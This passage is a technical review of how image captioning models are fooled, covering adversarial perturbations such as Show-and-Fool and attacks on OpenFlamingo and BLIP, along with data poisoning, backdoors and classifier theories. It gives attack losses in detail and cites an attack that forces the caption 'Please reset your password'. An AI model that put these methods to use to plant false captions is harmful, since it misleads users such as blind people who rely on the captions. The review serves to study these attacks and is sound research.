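# Why image captioning models trained on web image-text data can be manipulated

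## How an image captioner works and what it means to manipulate one

An image captioner is a model that writes a sentence describing a picture. For a photograph of a road junction, it might write "a stop sign on the corner of a street". Blind people listen to these captions in place of the picture, search engines can index images by them, social media platforms can screen uploads with them, and researchers use them to train other models.

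Captioners are also easy to manipulate. Since 2017, researchers have made them write sentences the researchers chose by altering pictures too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker can also plant false examples in a captioner's training data. Papers on these attacks often attribute the weakness to how the models are built and to the enormous, untidy collections of web images they are trained on. That explanation may be wrong, or right for one kind of attack but not another, and judging it takes some knowledge of how a captioner turns a photograph into a sentence.

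### From pixels to words

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) presented *BLIP*, a captioner built at Salesforce Research. It captioned one of their example photographs "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". To write a caption, BLIP takes in the photograph as a square of 384 by 384 pixels, each made up of three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The encoder, the part that turns the image into feature vectors (lists of numbers), cuts the square into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all, each 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, adds one vector to represent the whole picture, and passes all 577 through a stack of layers in which every vector takes in information from every other. By the last layer, a vector that began as a patch of empty sky can also carry information about the birds beside it.

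The decoder writes the caption one word at a time. It begins with a start marker and computes how probable each entry in its vocabulary is as the next word. It does this using cross-attention layers, which compare the words written so far with the encoder's vectors and mix in the vectors most relevant to the next word. After writing "a", the decoder runs again to produce "flock", then "of", then "birds", and continues until it produces a stop marker. The picture reaches the decoder only through the encoder's vectors, so a change to the pixels that moves those vectors far enough can change the caption. Each word also becomes part of the input for the next, so an early wrong word leads the decoder to choose later words that fit it.

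A captioner can pick words from the probabilities in more than one way. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, kept the 20 best partial sentences at every step, a procedure known as beam search. Keeping only the best one lowered their BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human captions, by about 2 points. Li and colleagues instead drew words at random from among the more likely ones when they wanted varied captions. The term "encoder-decoder" fits both models loosely, but their architectures differ. The encoder in *Show and Tell* is a convolutional network, which builds up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and it passes the decoder a single vector, once, before the first word.

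### What the model learns from

Vinyals and colleagues trained their captioner on pictures for which people had already written captions. For a picture $I$ and a caption $S$ made up of the start marker $S_0$ and then the words $S_1, \dots, S_N$, the last of which is the stop marker, the loss is

$$L(I,S) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the caption's words, given the image and the earlier words. If the decoder gave a word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gave the word a probability of 0.01, the word adds 4.6. Training calculates which direction to move each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this over the whole dataset. BLIP's decoder learns from essentially the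 same loss.

Many captioners reuse an image encoder that has already been trained contrastively instead of training one from scratch on this loss. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used contrastive training for OpenAI's CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A batch of $N$ images with their texts contains $N$ real pairs and $N^2-N$ wrong pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs (how nearly their two vectors point the same way) and lowers it for the wrong ones, so the model learns to match each image to its text among the $N$ in the batch, and each text to its image. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so every step involved more than a billion wrong pairings. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the words of each caption, but the contrastive task taught the encoder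 to recognise objects far more efficiently. A captioner can then keep the image encoder and attach a decoder. OpenFlamingo, an open-source model used in several attacks, joins a CLIP encoder to a language model of 7 billion parameters. BLIP-2, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it, connects a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model and keeps the weights of both frozen. The original BLIP trains simultaneously on a contrastive loss, the captioning loss and a loss for telling matched pairs from mismatched ones.

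The data differ as much as the losses. Vinyals and colleagues took 82,783 training images from COCO, the standard collection of hand-written captions, in which paid annotators wrote five sentences for each image. Web image-text pairs are images collected from web pages with the text found beside them, usually the alt-text, a description the page's author attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs from the internet. BLIP was trained first on 14 million images, most of them from the web, or on 129 million in its larger version, and then on COCO. Web text often describes the image poorly. The photograph of the birds came with the text "from bridge near my house", which may well be true but would teach a model nothing about birds.

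### Changing the picture or changing the data

An attacker can manipulate a captioner at two moments. One is while the model is in use, when the attacker can change the picture. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, did this to OpenFlamingo. Their method resembles training and uses the same captioning loss, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. To obtain a chosen sentence $\hat{S}$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the picture that makes $L(I+\delta,\hat{S})$ small. To spoil the true caption $S$, the attacker makes $L(I+\delta,S)$ large. Each round computes how the loss responds to every pixel value, shifts the values accordingly, and trims any shift that has grown too big. Schlarmann and Hein ran 500 rounds per picture for most of their measurements. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a change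 to an image computed to make a model err while people still see the same scene.

An attacker can also act before training by poisoning the data, which means adding false examples to change what the model learns. For instance, the attacker might publish pictures with misleading text where dataset builders will collect them. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured square, appears in the image. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) cites work from 2023 that planted backdoors in captioners. Poisoning requires a way to influence the training data, which perturbing a picture does not, so a cause that explains one attack may not explain the other.

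### Measuring an attack

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. At ε = 1/255, a red value of 120 may change only to 119 or 121; at 4/255, it may land anywhere from 116 to 124. Some attacks constrain the change differently, so numbers from different papers do not convert neatly into one another. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) penalised the total size of the change over the whole picture. Parekh limits the number of altered patches, and altering 7 out of 577 was enough to force the chosen caption in 94–96% of trials.

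In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the caption. Chen and colleagues altered a photograph of a stop sign so that *Show and Tell* captioned it "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." They also tried a looser version that only requires the caption to include certain keywords. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", a picture of a cake was captioned as a dog and a cat playing with a frisbee. An untargeted attack succeeds if the caption is wrong in any way. In one by Schlarmann and Hein, a herd of grazing horses was captioned as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket.

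All of these examples come from white-box attacks, which use the model's weights and gradients (a gradient measures how the loss changes with each input value). Anyone can mount one against a model with published weights. A black-box attacker has neither, for example when a commercial service returns captions but keeps its model private. Such an attacker is dangerous because of transfer, where an image computed against one model also works against another. Chen and colleagues altered a picture of a bathroom so that *Show and Tell* captioned it as a man riding a wave on a surfboard. They then ran the same file through Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner with an added attention mechanism, and got "A man on a surfboard in the air." This image needed about seven times as much total distortion, by their measure, as their average attack on a single model.

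Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong or chosen output, but studies define success differently. Chen and colleagues count a targeted caption as a success only if it matches the target exactly, while Schlarmann and Hein accept any output that contains the target. Even within one study, the rate depends on the target sentence and on how long the attack runs. At a budget of 1/255, with no example images in the prompt, OpenFlamingo produced "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of pictures, but a longer sentence about vaccine side effects for only 4%. In a smaller trial of 100 pictures, the targeted rate was 12% after 100 rounds of computation and 83% after 5,000. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack was stopped too early.

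Untargeted attacks need a measure of how bad the caption has become, and most papers use CIDEr, from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*. It scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The method breaks every caption into sequences of one to four words and gives each sequence more weight the rarer it is across the dataset, so that "eagle" counts for much more than "a". For sequences of length $n$, the score of a caption $c$ against $m$ human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$ is the average cosine similarity of their weight vectors $g^n$:

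$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert},$$

and the final figure averages over the four lengths. Papers report it on a scale where good captioners pass 100; BLIP's best on COCO is 136.7. Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack took OpenFlamingo from 84.01 to 9.59 at a budget of 1/255. For comparison, they shuffled human captions among the pictures and found that these scored about 3. CIDEr measures wording, though, and wording is a poor guide to harm. A caption that is right in everything but the dose on a medicine box would keep most of its score.

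### Who relies on the sentence

The medicine box is a realistic case. The WebAIM Million survey of web accessibility found images without alternative text on 55.5% of home pages, so blind readers often have a machine's description or none. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used a description app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants made 551 diary entries and used the app to identify medications, confirm dosages and check food for allergens, among other things. They rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. The app's initial descriptions were very accurate, but 22.2% of its answers to their questions were incorrect, some subtly, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

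This study involved ordinary errors rather than attacks, and it bears on manipulation only because it shows how much users depend on the text. Other research suggests that a false caption would often go unnoticed. In *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) interviewed and observed six blind and visually impaired people, and found that when a caption did not fit its context, people made up details to reconcile the two. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment with food packages in which blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after repeated tries. Blind users can check by touch or by asking a sighted friend, but *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that they cannot independently confirm what the system reports. The likely attacker here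 is a third party who publishes the picture, a setting Schlarmann and Hein chose deliberately. The user is honest and takes a planted request to reset a password for the model's own output.

A manipulated caption can also cause errors in other software that uses it. An image search engine that indexes pictures by their captions will file a manipulated picture under the wrong words. A moderation system that scans captions for banned terms will miss an offensive caption if the attacker makes the captioner use a slang equivalent, an evasion that Parekh describes. Captions can also become training data. Li and colleagues used BLIP to write new captions for web images, discarded captions that did not match using a filter, and trained a new model on what remained. If a manipulated picture caused the captioner to write a false caption, both would enter the new model's training data unless the filter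 removed them. The filter and the captioner came from the same pre-trained model, so the filter might well fail on the same picture.

### The claim and its rival

Parekh's abstract opens by saying that captioners are encoder-decoder models trained on large image-text datasets, "making them susceptible to adversarial attacks". This sentence combines at least three claims that could be true or false separately.

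One explanation is the model's design. If it is right, captioners with an encoder and a decoder should fail whatever data they were trained on, and models without a decoder should hold up better. A second explanation is the amount of data, in which case training an otherwise identical captioner on more pairs should make it easier to fool. The third is that the data is noisy and comes from the open web, so the model learns wrong associations from mismatched text, and strangers can put what they like into the dataset. The effects of amount and noise are hard to separate because the two tend to grow together. The 115 million images added to BLIP's training set, for example, also came with noisier text. Cleaning the captions of the 14-million-image set raised BLIP's CIDEr on COCO from 127.8 to 129.7, but that gain was on ordinary photographs that nobody had tampered with, so it doesn't settle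 which explanation is right.

*CaptionFool* does not settle which of these claims is right, because Parekh attacked only BLIP, which combines the design, the quantity and the noise. Parekh also remarks that current models "prioritize accuracy over robustness", which hints that the ordinary training objective is to blame, whatever the data. The captioning loss is summed only over the unaltered training pictures, with no term for pictures that differ from them by one step in every pixel value. A captioner could therefore reach near-zero loss on a flawless, hand-written dataset and still write nonsense for a near-copy of a training picture. If this explanation is right, better data would help little and a different loss would help a lot. Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images, is the natural test. Older evidence also bears on the question, because researchers found the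 same weakness in image classifiers, which have no decoder and write no sentences, several years before anyone attacked a captioner.

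## Explanations of adversarial examples found in image classifiers, 2013–2019

An image classifier chooses one label for a picture from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that tiny changes to the pixels can mislead it, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Security researchers had already studied inputs built to get past spam filters and malware detectors, but these changes were too small to see, and the method worked on every picture the team tried. Over the next six years, researchers proposed several explanations, which researchers studying captioners later drew on. The explanations differ on whether the fault lies in the model, in the training data or in what training rewards.

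### The discovery

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given a picture $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

Here $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss on the wrong label. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a column of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

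Random noise had a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The classifiers therefore tolerated large changes in most directions but failed after small changes in a few particular ones.

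The changes also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. A network trained on one half misclassified 5.9% of images altered to fool a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused errors on under 3%. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness cannot come entirely from quirks of particular images.

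Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" so improbable that a test set never includes one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near almost any picture. They also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change to its input. These limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product, leaving aside the normalisation layers, is roughly 790,000. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that any real change is magnified that much. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that it also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

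### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs no pockets. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker may change every value by at most ε, the score moves by

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+\delta_i)-\sum_i w_i x_i=\sum_i w_i\delta_i\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

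The attacker reaches this maximum by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. Each change is small, but they all raise the score.

A colour picture of 384 by 384 pixels, BLIP's input size, has 442,368 values. Suppose every weight is 0.001 in size and the perturbation budget is 4/255, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An aligned change, which moves each value by the full budget in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the score by $442{,}368 \times 0.001 \times 4/255 \approx 6.9$. If the attacker instead picks each sign at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{442{,}368} \times 0.001 \times 4/255 \approx 0.01$. The aligned change is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{442{,}368}$, or about 665. If the score is the log-odds of a label, a shift of 6.9 can raise its probability from 3% to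 97%, whereas a shift of 0.01 raises it from 50% to about 50.3%. This explains why adversarial changes affect the score so much more than random noise does, without assuming anything unusual about the model.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. If so, an attacker should be able to fool a deep network in a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the picture and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

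$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

On MNIST, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of images altered with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although the nearly black-and-white digits remained legible. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error on the original images had 99% error on altered ones. The linear classifier's failure is hard to explain with any theory that attributes adversarial examples to depth or complexity. Averaging the outputs of twelve networks barely helped, with 91.1% error on images altered to fool the whole group.

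Transfer between models also follows from the argument. A perturbation only has to point roughly along another model's weights to fool it, and models that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier images computed to fool the deep network. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier picked the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a network that behaves much less linearly because its units respond only near particular stored points.

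By 2016 the linear explanation was "currently generally accepted", according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Many networks are built from linear pieces, each covering a small region of possible inputs, and under this explanation a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path from one to the other crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems right for the assumption as stated, but the small changes can still add up if the pieces along the path all slope roughly the same way.

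The bigger gap in the linear explanation is that it doesn't show why training would settle on weights that depend on very faint differences between pictures. Ordinary differences between pictures pass through the same sum of 442,368 terms, so a shift of 6.9 is large only if ordinary scores are small by comparison. With weights of equal size, the attack succeeds when pictures of different classes differ, on average, by less than 4/255 per value along the signs of the weights.

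The vulnerable directions are much the same from one picture to the next. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built a single perturbation that changes the label of most pictures. Their procedure goes through a set of images, adds the smallest extra change that alters the label of each image not yet fooled, and trims the total whenever it exceeds a size limit. With a limit of 10/255 and a set of 10,000 images, it changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A perturbation computed against one of them, VGG-19, changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five.

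To find out why, they computed the smallest change that would produce a wrong label for each of many pictures and found that most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions fooled one network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random change of the same size. Shared directions save an attacker from computing a new perturbation for every picture. They also suggest that the cause is something the networks learn about pictures in general.

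### Patterns that predict the label but people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the faint differences are real information. In their terms, a feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

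$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

The shape of a dog's ears would be a robust feature in this sense. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs might be useful but not robust, because a small perturbation can erase it or replace it with a texture typical of cats. Training for accuracy rewards both kinds of feature equally, so a classifier learns both.

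The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) trains a classifier on images that all look mislabelled. The researchers took each training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then replaced the true label with the target. For example, a picture of a dog that the classifier now took for a cat was labelled a cat in the new training set, although anyone would still see a dog. Finally, they trained a new classifier on these images and labels and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

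They picked the target at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as giving every dog the target "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test, because a classifier that learned what dogs visibly look like would mislabel dogs in the test photographs as cats. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and from a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

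| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifier had learned something from the perturbations that also applied to real photographs, which would be impossible if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

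Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial training to make a classifier resistant to adversarial examples, then built a set of images that kept only the features this classifier used. A new network trained on those images in the ordinary way was considerably more robust than one trained on the original images. The researchers concluded that vulnerability depends on the dataset as well as the training method. The evidence for this is a little circular, since adversarial training had selected which features to keep.

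*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of replies published in the online journal *Distill*. In one reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of visible features. He found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. Leakage can't raise accuracy under the fixed rule, where the visible features point to the wrong class, so the 43.7% and 64.4% results are harder to dismiss.

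Another objection was that the new classifier had merely copied the old one. In the exchange published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas's team replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out copying weights. They added that if the new network has learned the old one's features, that is what they had hypothesized.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was a stronger challenge to the theory's scope. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and that teach a new network nothing useful about real images. These examples come from faults in one classifier, not from patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and claimed only that useful but fragile features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

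The dispute has continued. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial images exploit these features but argues that others are "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. The theory now seems to explain attacks that transfer between models better than it explains those that do not, for which it is incomplete.

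### Too few examples for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many training examples a classifier needs to be accurate on ordinary inputs, and how many to stay accurate under attack. They worked this out for an artificial dataset in which each "picture" is a list of $d$ numbers. A coin toss picks the label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the picture is the class average $y\theta^*$ plus independent random noise of standard deviation σ on every number:

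$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta^*,\sigma^2 I).$$

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" sets the length of the mean vector $\theta^*$ to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in a picture, so each entry is about 1 in size. It lets the noise grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so in a large picture the noise in each value is much larger than the signal.

A single labelled example $(x_1,y_1)$ is nevertheless enough for ordinary accuracy. With high probability, a linear classifier with weights $y_1x_1$ has an error of at most 1%, because the signal in the score adds up to about $d$ over all $d$ numbers, while most of the noise cancels.

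The same classifier falls to the linear attack. Its weights contain the noise from that one example, so each is about σ in size, and the attacker can shift the score by roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$. This exceeds the signal once ε passes about $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples cuts the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the attacker's shift falls below the signal when $n$ reaches about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice, for ε up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning method of any kind can do well with many fewer. If

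$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant $c$, then the expected error under attack is almost one half, no better than ignoring the picture. At a fixed ε, a picture with 100 times as many numbers needs about ten times as many examples for robust accuracy, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy. Lecture notes under the title *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) restate the $\sqrt d$ result and add, from related work, that robust models also need many parameters.

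The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second artificial dataset in which every number is either $-1$ or $+1$, like a pixel that is fully black or fully white. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples for robustness. Adding a step that rounds each number back to $-1$ or $+1$ removed the attacker's changes, and one example was again enough. A similar step made networks much more robust on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but had no noticeable effect on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A classifier's design can therefore remove the weakness when it matches a known regularity in the data, but ordinary photographs lack such a convenient regularity.

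Schmidt and colleagues' experiments on real images all pointed towards a shortage of data. After adversarial training, their network classified the CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer examples than accuracy under attack. The theorem may not apply to photographs. The researchers noted that real images may contain less noise than their model does, or that a learning method may exploit prior knowledge of what images look like.

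If, under this theory, vulnerability comes from having too few examples, adding more should reduce it, which contradicts the common claim that huge training sets make captioners susceptible. How far this holds depends on how the model is trained. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, the weakness comes entirely from estimation error, because nearly all of the class signal is large enough to survive the attack. Plain averaging therefore becomes robust as examples accumulate, without any special loss function.

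Ilyas and colleagues analysed a different pair of Gaussian classes, in which the noise can be larger in some directions than in others. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relies heavily on directions with little noise, because small differences there are reliable evidence of the class. An attacker can therefore mislead it with small changes in those directions. With more data, the classifier only weights these directions more accurately, so it stays vulnerable even with unlimited examples. Training against the attacker reduces its reliance on them.

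Under both theories, more data can help when training includes adversarial images. The theories differ on whether it helps in ordinary training, and the answer depends on whether real photographs contain many fragile but useful patterns. The mislabelled-image experiment suggests that they do, so the safest reading of Schmidt and colleagues is that extra data helps mainly in adversarial training.

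### What the explanations predict for a captioner

None of these explanations depends on a decoder, so an attacker who can exploit accumulated small changes or fragile features in a classifier should be able to exploit them in a captioner's encoder. But a chosen sentence is harder to obtain than a chosen label, because the decoder scores each word separately and one perturbation has to raise the scores of all the target words in turn. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once. Longer target sentences should therefore require a larger perturbation or a longer search. This fits the low success rate of the vaccine sentence against OpenFlamingo, though that sentence may also simply have been less probable.

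If fragile features are the main cause, a perturbation that fools one captioner should often fool others trained on similar pictures, even when their designs differ, and a single perturbation should spoil the captions of many photographs. Attacks that exploit bugs in one set of weights should do neither. If an attack fails to transfer, that is therefore weak evidence that the second captioner is safe, because the attacker may have found a bug in the first model rather than a feature that both share.

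Image classifiers can be fooled by adversarial examples even when their training data contains no noisy captions. They failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where each image has only a label from a short, fixed list. Mismatched alt-text might teach a captioning model additional false associations, but cleaning the text would not remove the fragile patterns in the images. Training on adversarially perturbed images addresses the problem more directly. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on adversarial digits cut a network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on digits with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

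The linear account doesn't predict how the number of training pairs affects vulnerability, because its sum doesn't include the size of the training set. The features account comes closest to the popular claim, since a larger dataset could let an encoder learn fainter patterns that it would miss in a smaller one. Schmidt and colleagues' theory implies the reverse, that a captioner trained only on COCO would be easier to attack than one trained on BLIP's far larger collection, other things being equal.

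None of these theories cover poisoning, because they all concern attacks made after a model has been trained on uncorrupted data. Schmidt and colleagues explicitly treated corrupted training data as a separate problem.

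## Attacks on captioners trained on hand-written captions, 2017–2021

If captioners are easy to mislead because they are trained on noisy web text, those trained on carefully written captions should resist attack. The early attacks test this because they targeted captioners trained on COCO, a dataset of hand-written captions.

To collect the COCO captions, Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had to describe the important parts of each scene in at least eight words, without proper names or guesses about what happened before or after. The training set has 413,915 captions for 82,783 photographs. The photographs came from Flickr, a photo-sharing website, but the workers wrote the captions specifically for the dataset.

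Vinyals and colleagues started with an encoder already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a labelled collection roughly ten times as large as the hand-captioned datasets they used. For about 500,000 steps they trained only the decoder and kept the encoder fixed, because the erratic gradients from an untrained decoder would have ruined it. They then trained both together for another 100,000 steps. The 2017 attack that made a captioner describe a stop sign as a teddy bear used the open-source code for this captioner, with an Inception-v3 encoder.

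### Show-and-Fool

Chen and colleagues named that attack Show-and-Fool. For a picture $I$ with $n$ pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, it searches for the change δ that solves

$$\min_\delta\; c\cdot\text{loss}(I+\delta)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad I+\delta\in[-1,1]^n.$$

The loss shrinks as the caption approaches the target, the second term penalises the squared distortion, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. Chen and colleagues started with $c=1$ and multiplied it by ten until the attack worked, then tried values in between to find a smaller change that still worked. Running 1,000 steps took about 38 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

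The ordinary captioning loss for the target sentence would serve here, and they tried it, but their main experiments use logits. A logit is the decoder's raw score for a word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Write $z_t^{(k)}$ for the logit of vocabulary word $k$ at position $t$, when the decoder has received the target's earlier words. The loss for an exact caption is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\max\Big\{-\kappa,\;\max_{k\ne S_t}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\},$$

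where the sum leaves out the stop marker and κ is a safety margin. Suppose the target's second word is "dog", with a logit of 7, and its strongest rival is "horse", with 9. That position adds 2 to the loss. Once "dog" leads by the margin, which was usually 1, its term stays at −1 and the search works only on words that still trail. This saves distortion, because a word has to rank first but gains nothing from a probability of 0.99 over one of 0.6.

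For keywords $K_1,\dots,K_M$ that may appear anywhere in the caption, the loss takes each keyword's best position:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_t\max\Big\{-\kappa,\;\max_{k\ne K_j}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(K_j)}\Big\}.$$

The attacker now has no target sentence to feed to the decoder, so Chen and colleagues fed it the original caption and replaced this every five steps with the captioner's current output. They also had to stop keywords from competing for the same position. If "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely second words, both of their loss terms are small, yet only one word can go there. Wherever one keyword was already the most likely word, they therefore replaced the other keywords' terms with a large constant, which forced those keywords into other positions.

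On 1,000 COCO photographs, Show-and-Fool produced the exact target caption 95.8% of the time, with an average distortion of 2.213. It placed one, two or three keywords in 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% of cases. The ordinary captioning loss did about as well on exact captions, with 95.4% success and an average distortion of 1.858, so the result does not depend on using the logits. Placing two keywords (2.363) or three (2.626) required more distortion than producing a whole sentence, even though keywords specify less of the caption. This is probably because a complete target fixes which word to make more likely at each position, while the keyword search has to adjust every time the caption changes.

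These distortions are easier to judge in grey levels, the single steps of the 0-to-255 scale for pixel values. OpenVINO's *googlenet-v3*, a specification of Inception-v3, gives its input as 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, with 127.5 grey levels to each unit of the −1 to 1 scale. If Chen and colleagues used this standard size, the root-mean-square change per value was

$$\frac{2.213}{\sqrt{268{,}203}}\times127.5\approx0.54,$$

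or about half a grey level. Individual values can change by more, so this is not the same as a perturbation budget of half a level. An attacker who wanted to publish the picture might also need a somewhat larger change, because saving it would round every value to a whole level.

The 95.8% figure covers only target captions that Show-and-Tell had already generated for other photographs. Chen and colleagues chose these targets because they reasoned that a captioner could not produce, for instance, a passive sentence if it had never been trained on one. Show-and-Tell also had a small range of sentences. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of its best captions matched a training caption word for word, or 60% after they narrowed the beam search. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) briefly tried less familiar targets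 on three captioners. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell could produce a passive sentence, and none of the three could produce an attributive clause. An attacker could therefore make these captioners describe almost any everyday scene, but probably could not make them write a request to reset a password, as OpenFlamingo later did.

### How the decoder completes a false sentence

Each word the decoder writes influences the next, so it turns the altered features into a grammatical sentence about something else. By the chain rule, a caption's probability is the product of each word's probability given the picture and the preceding words.

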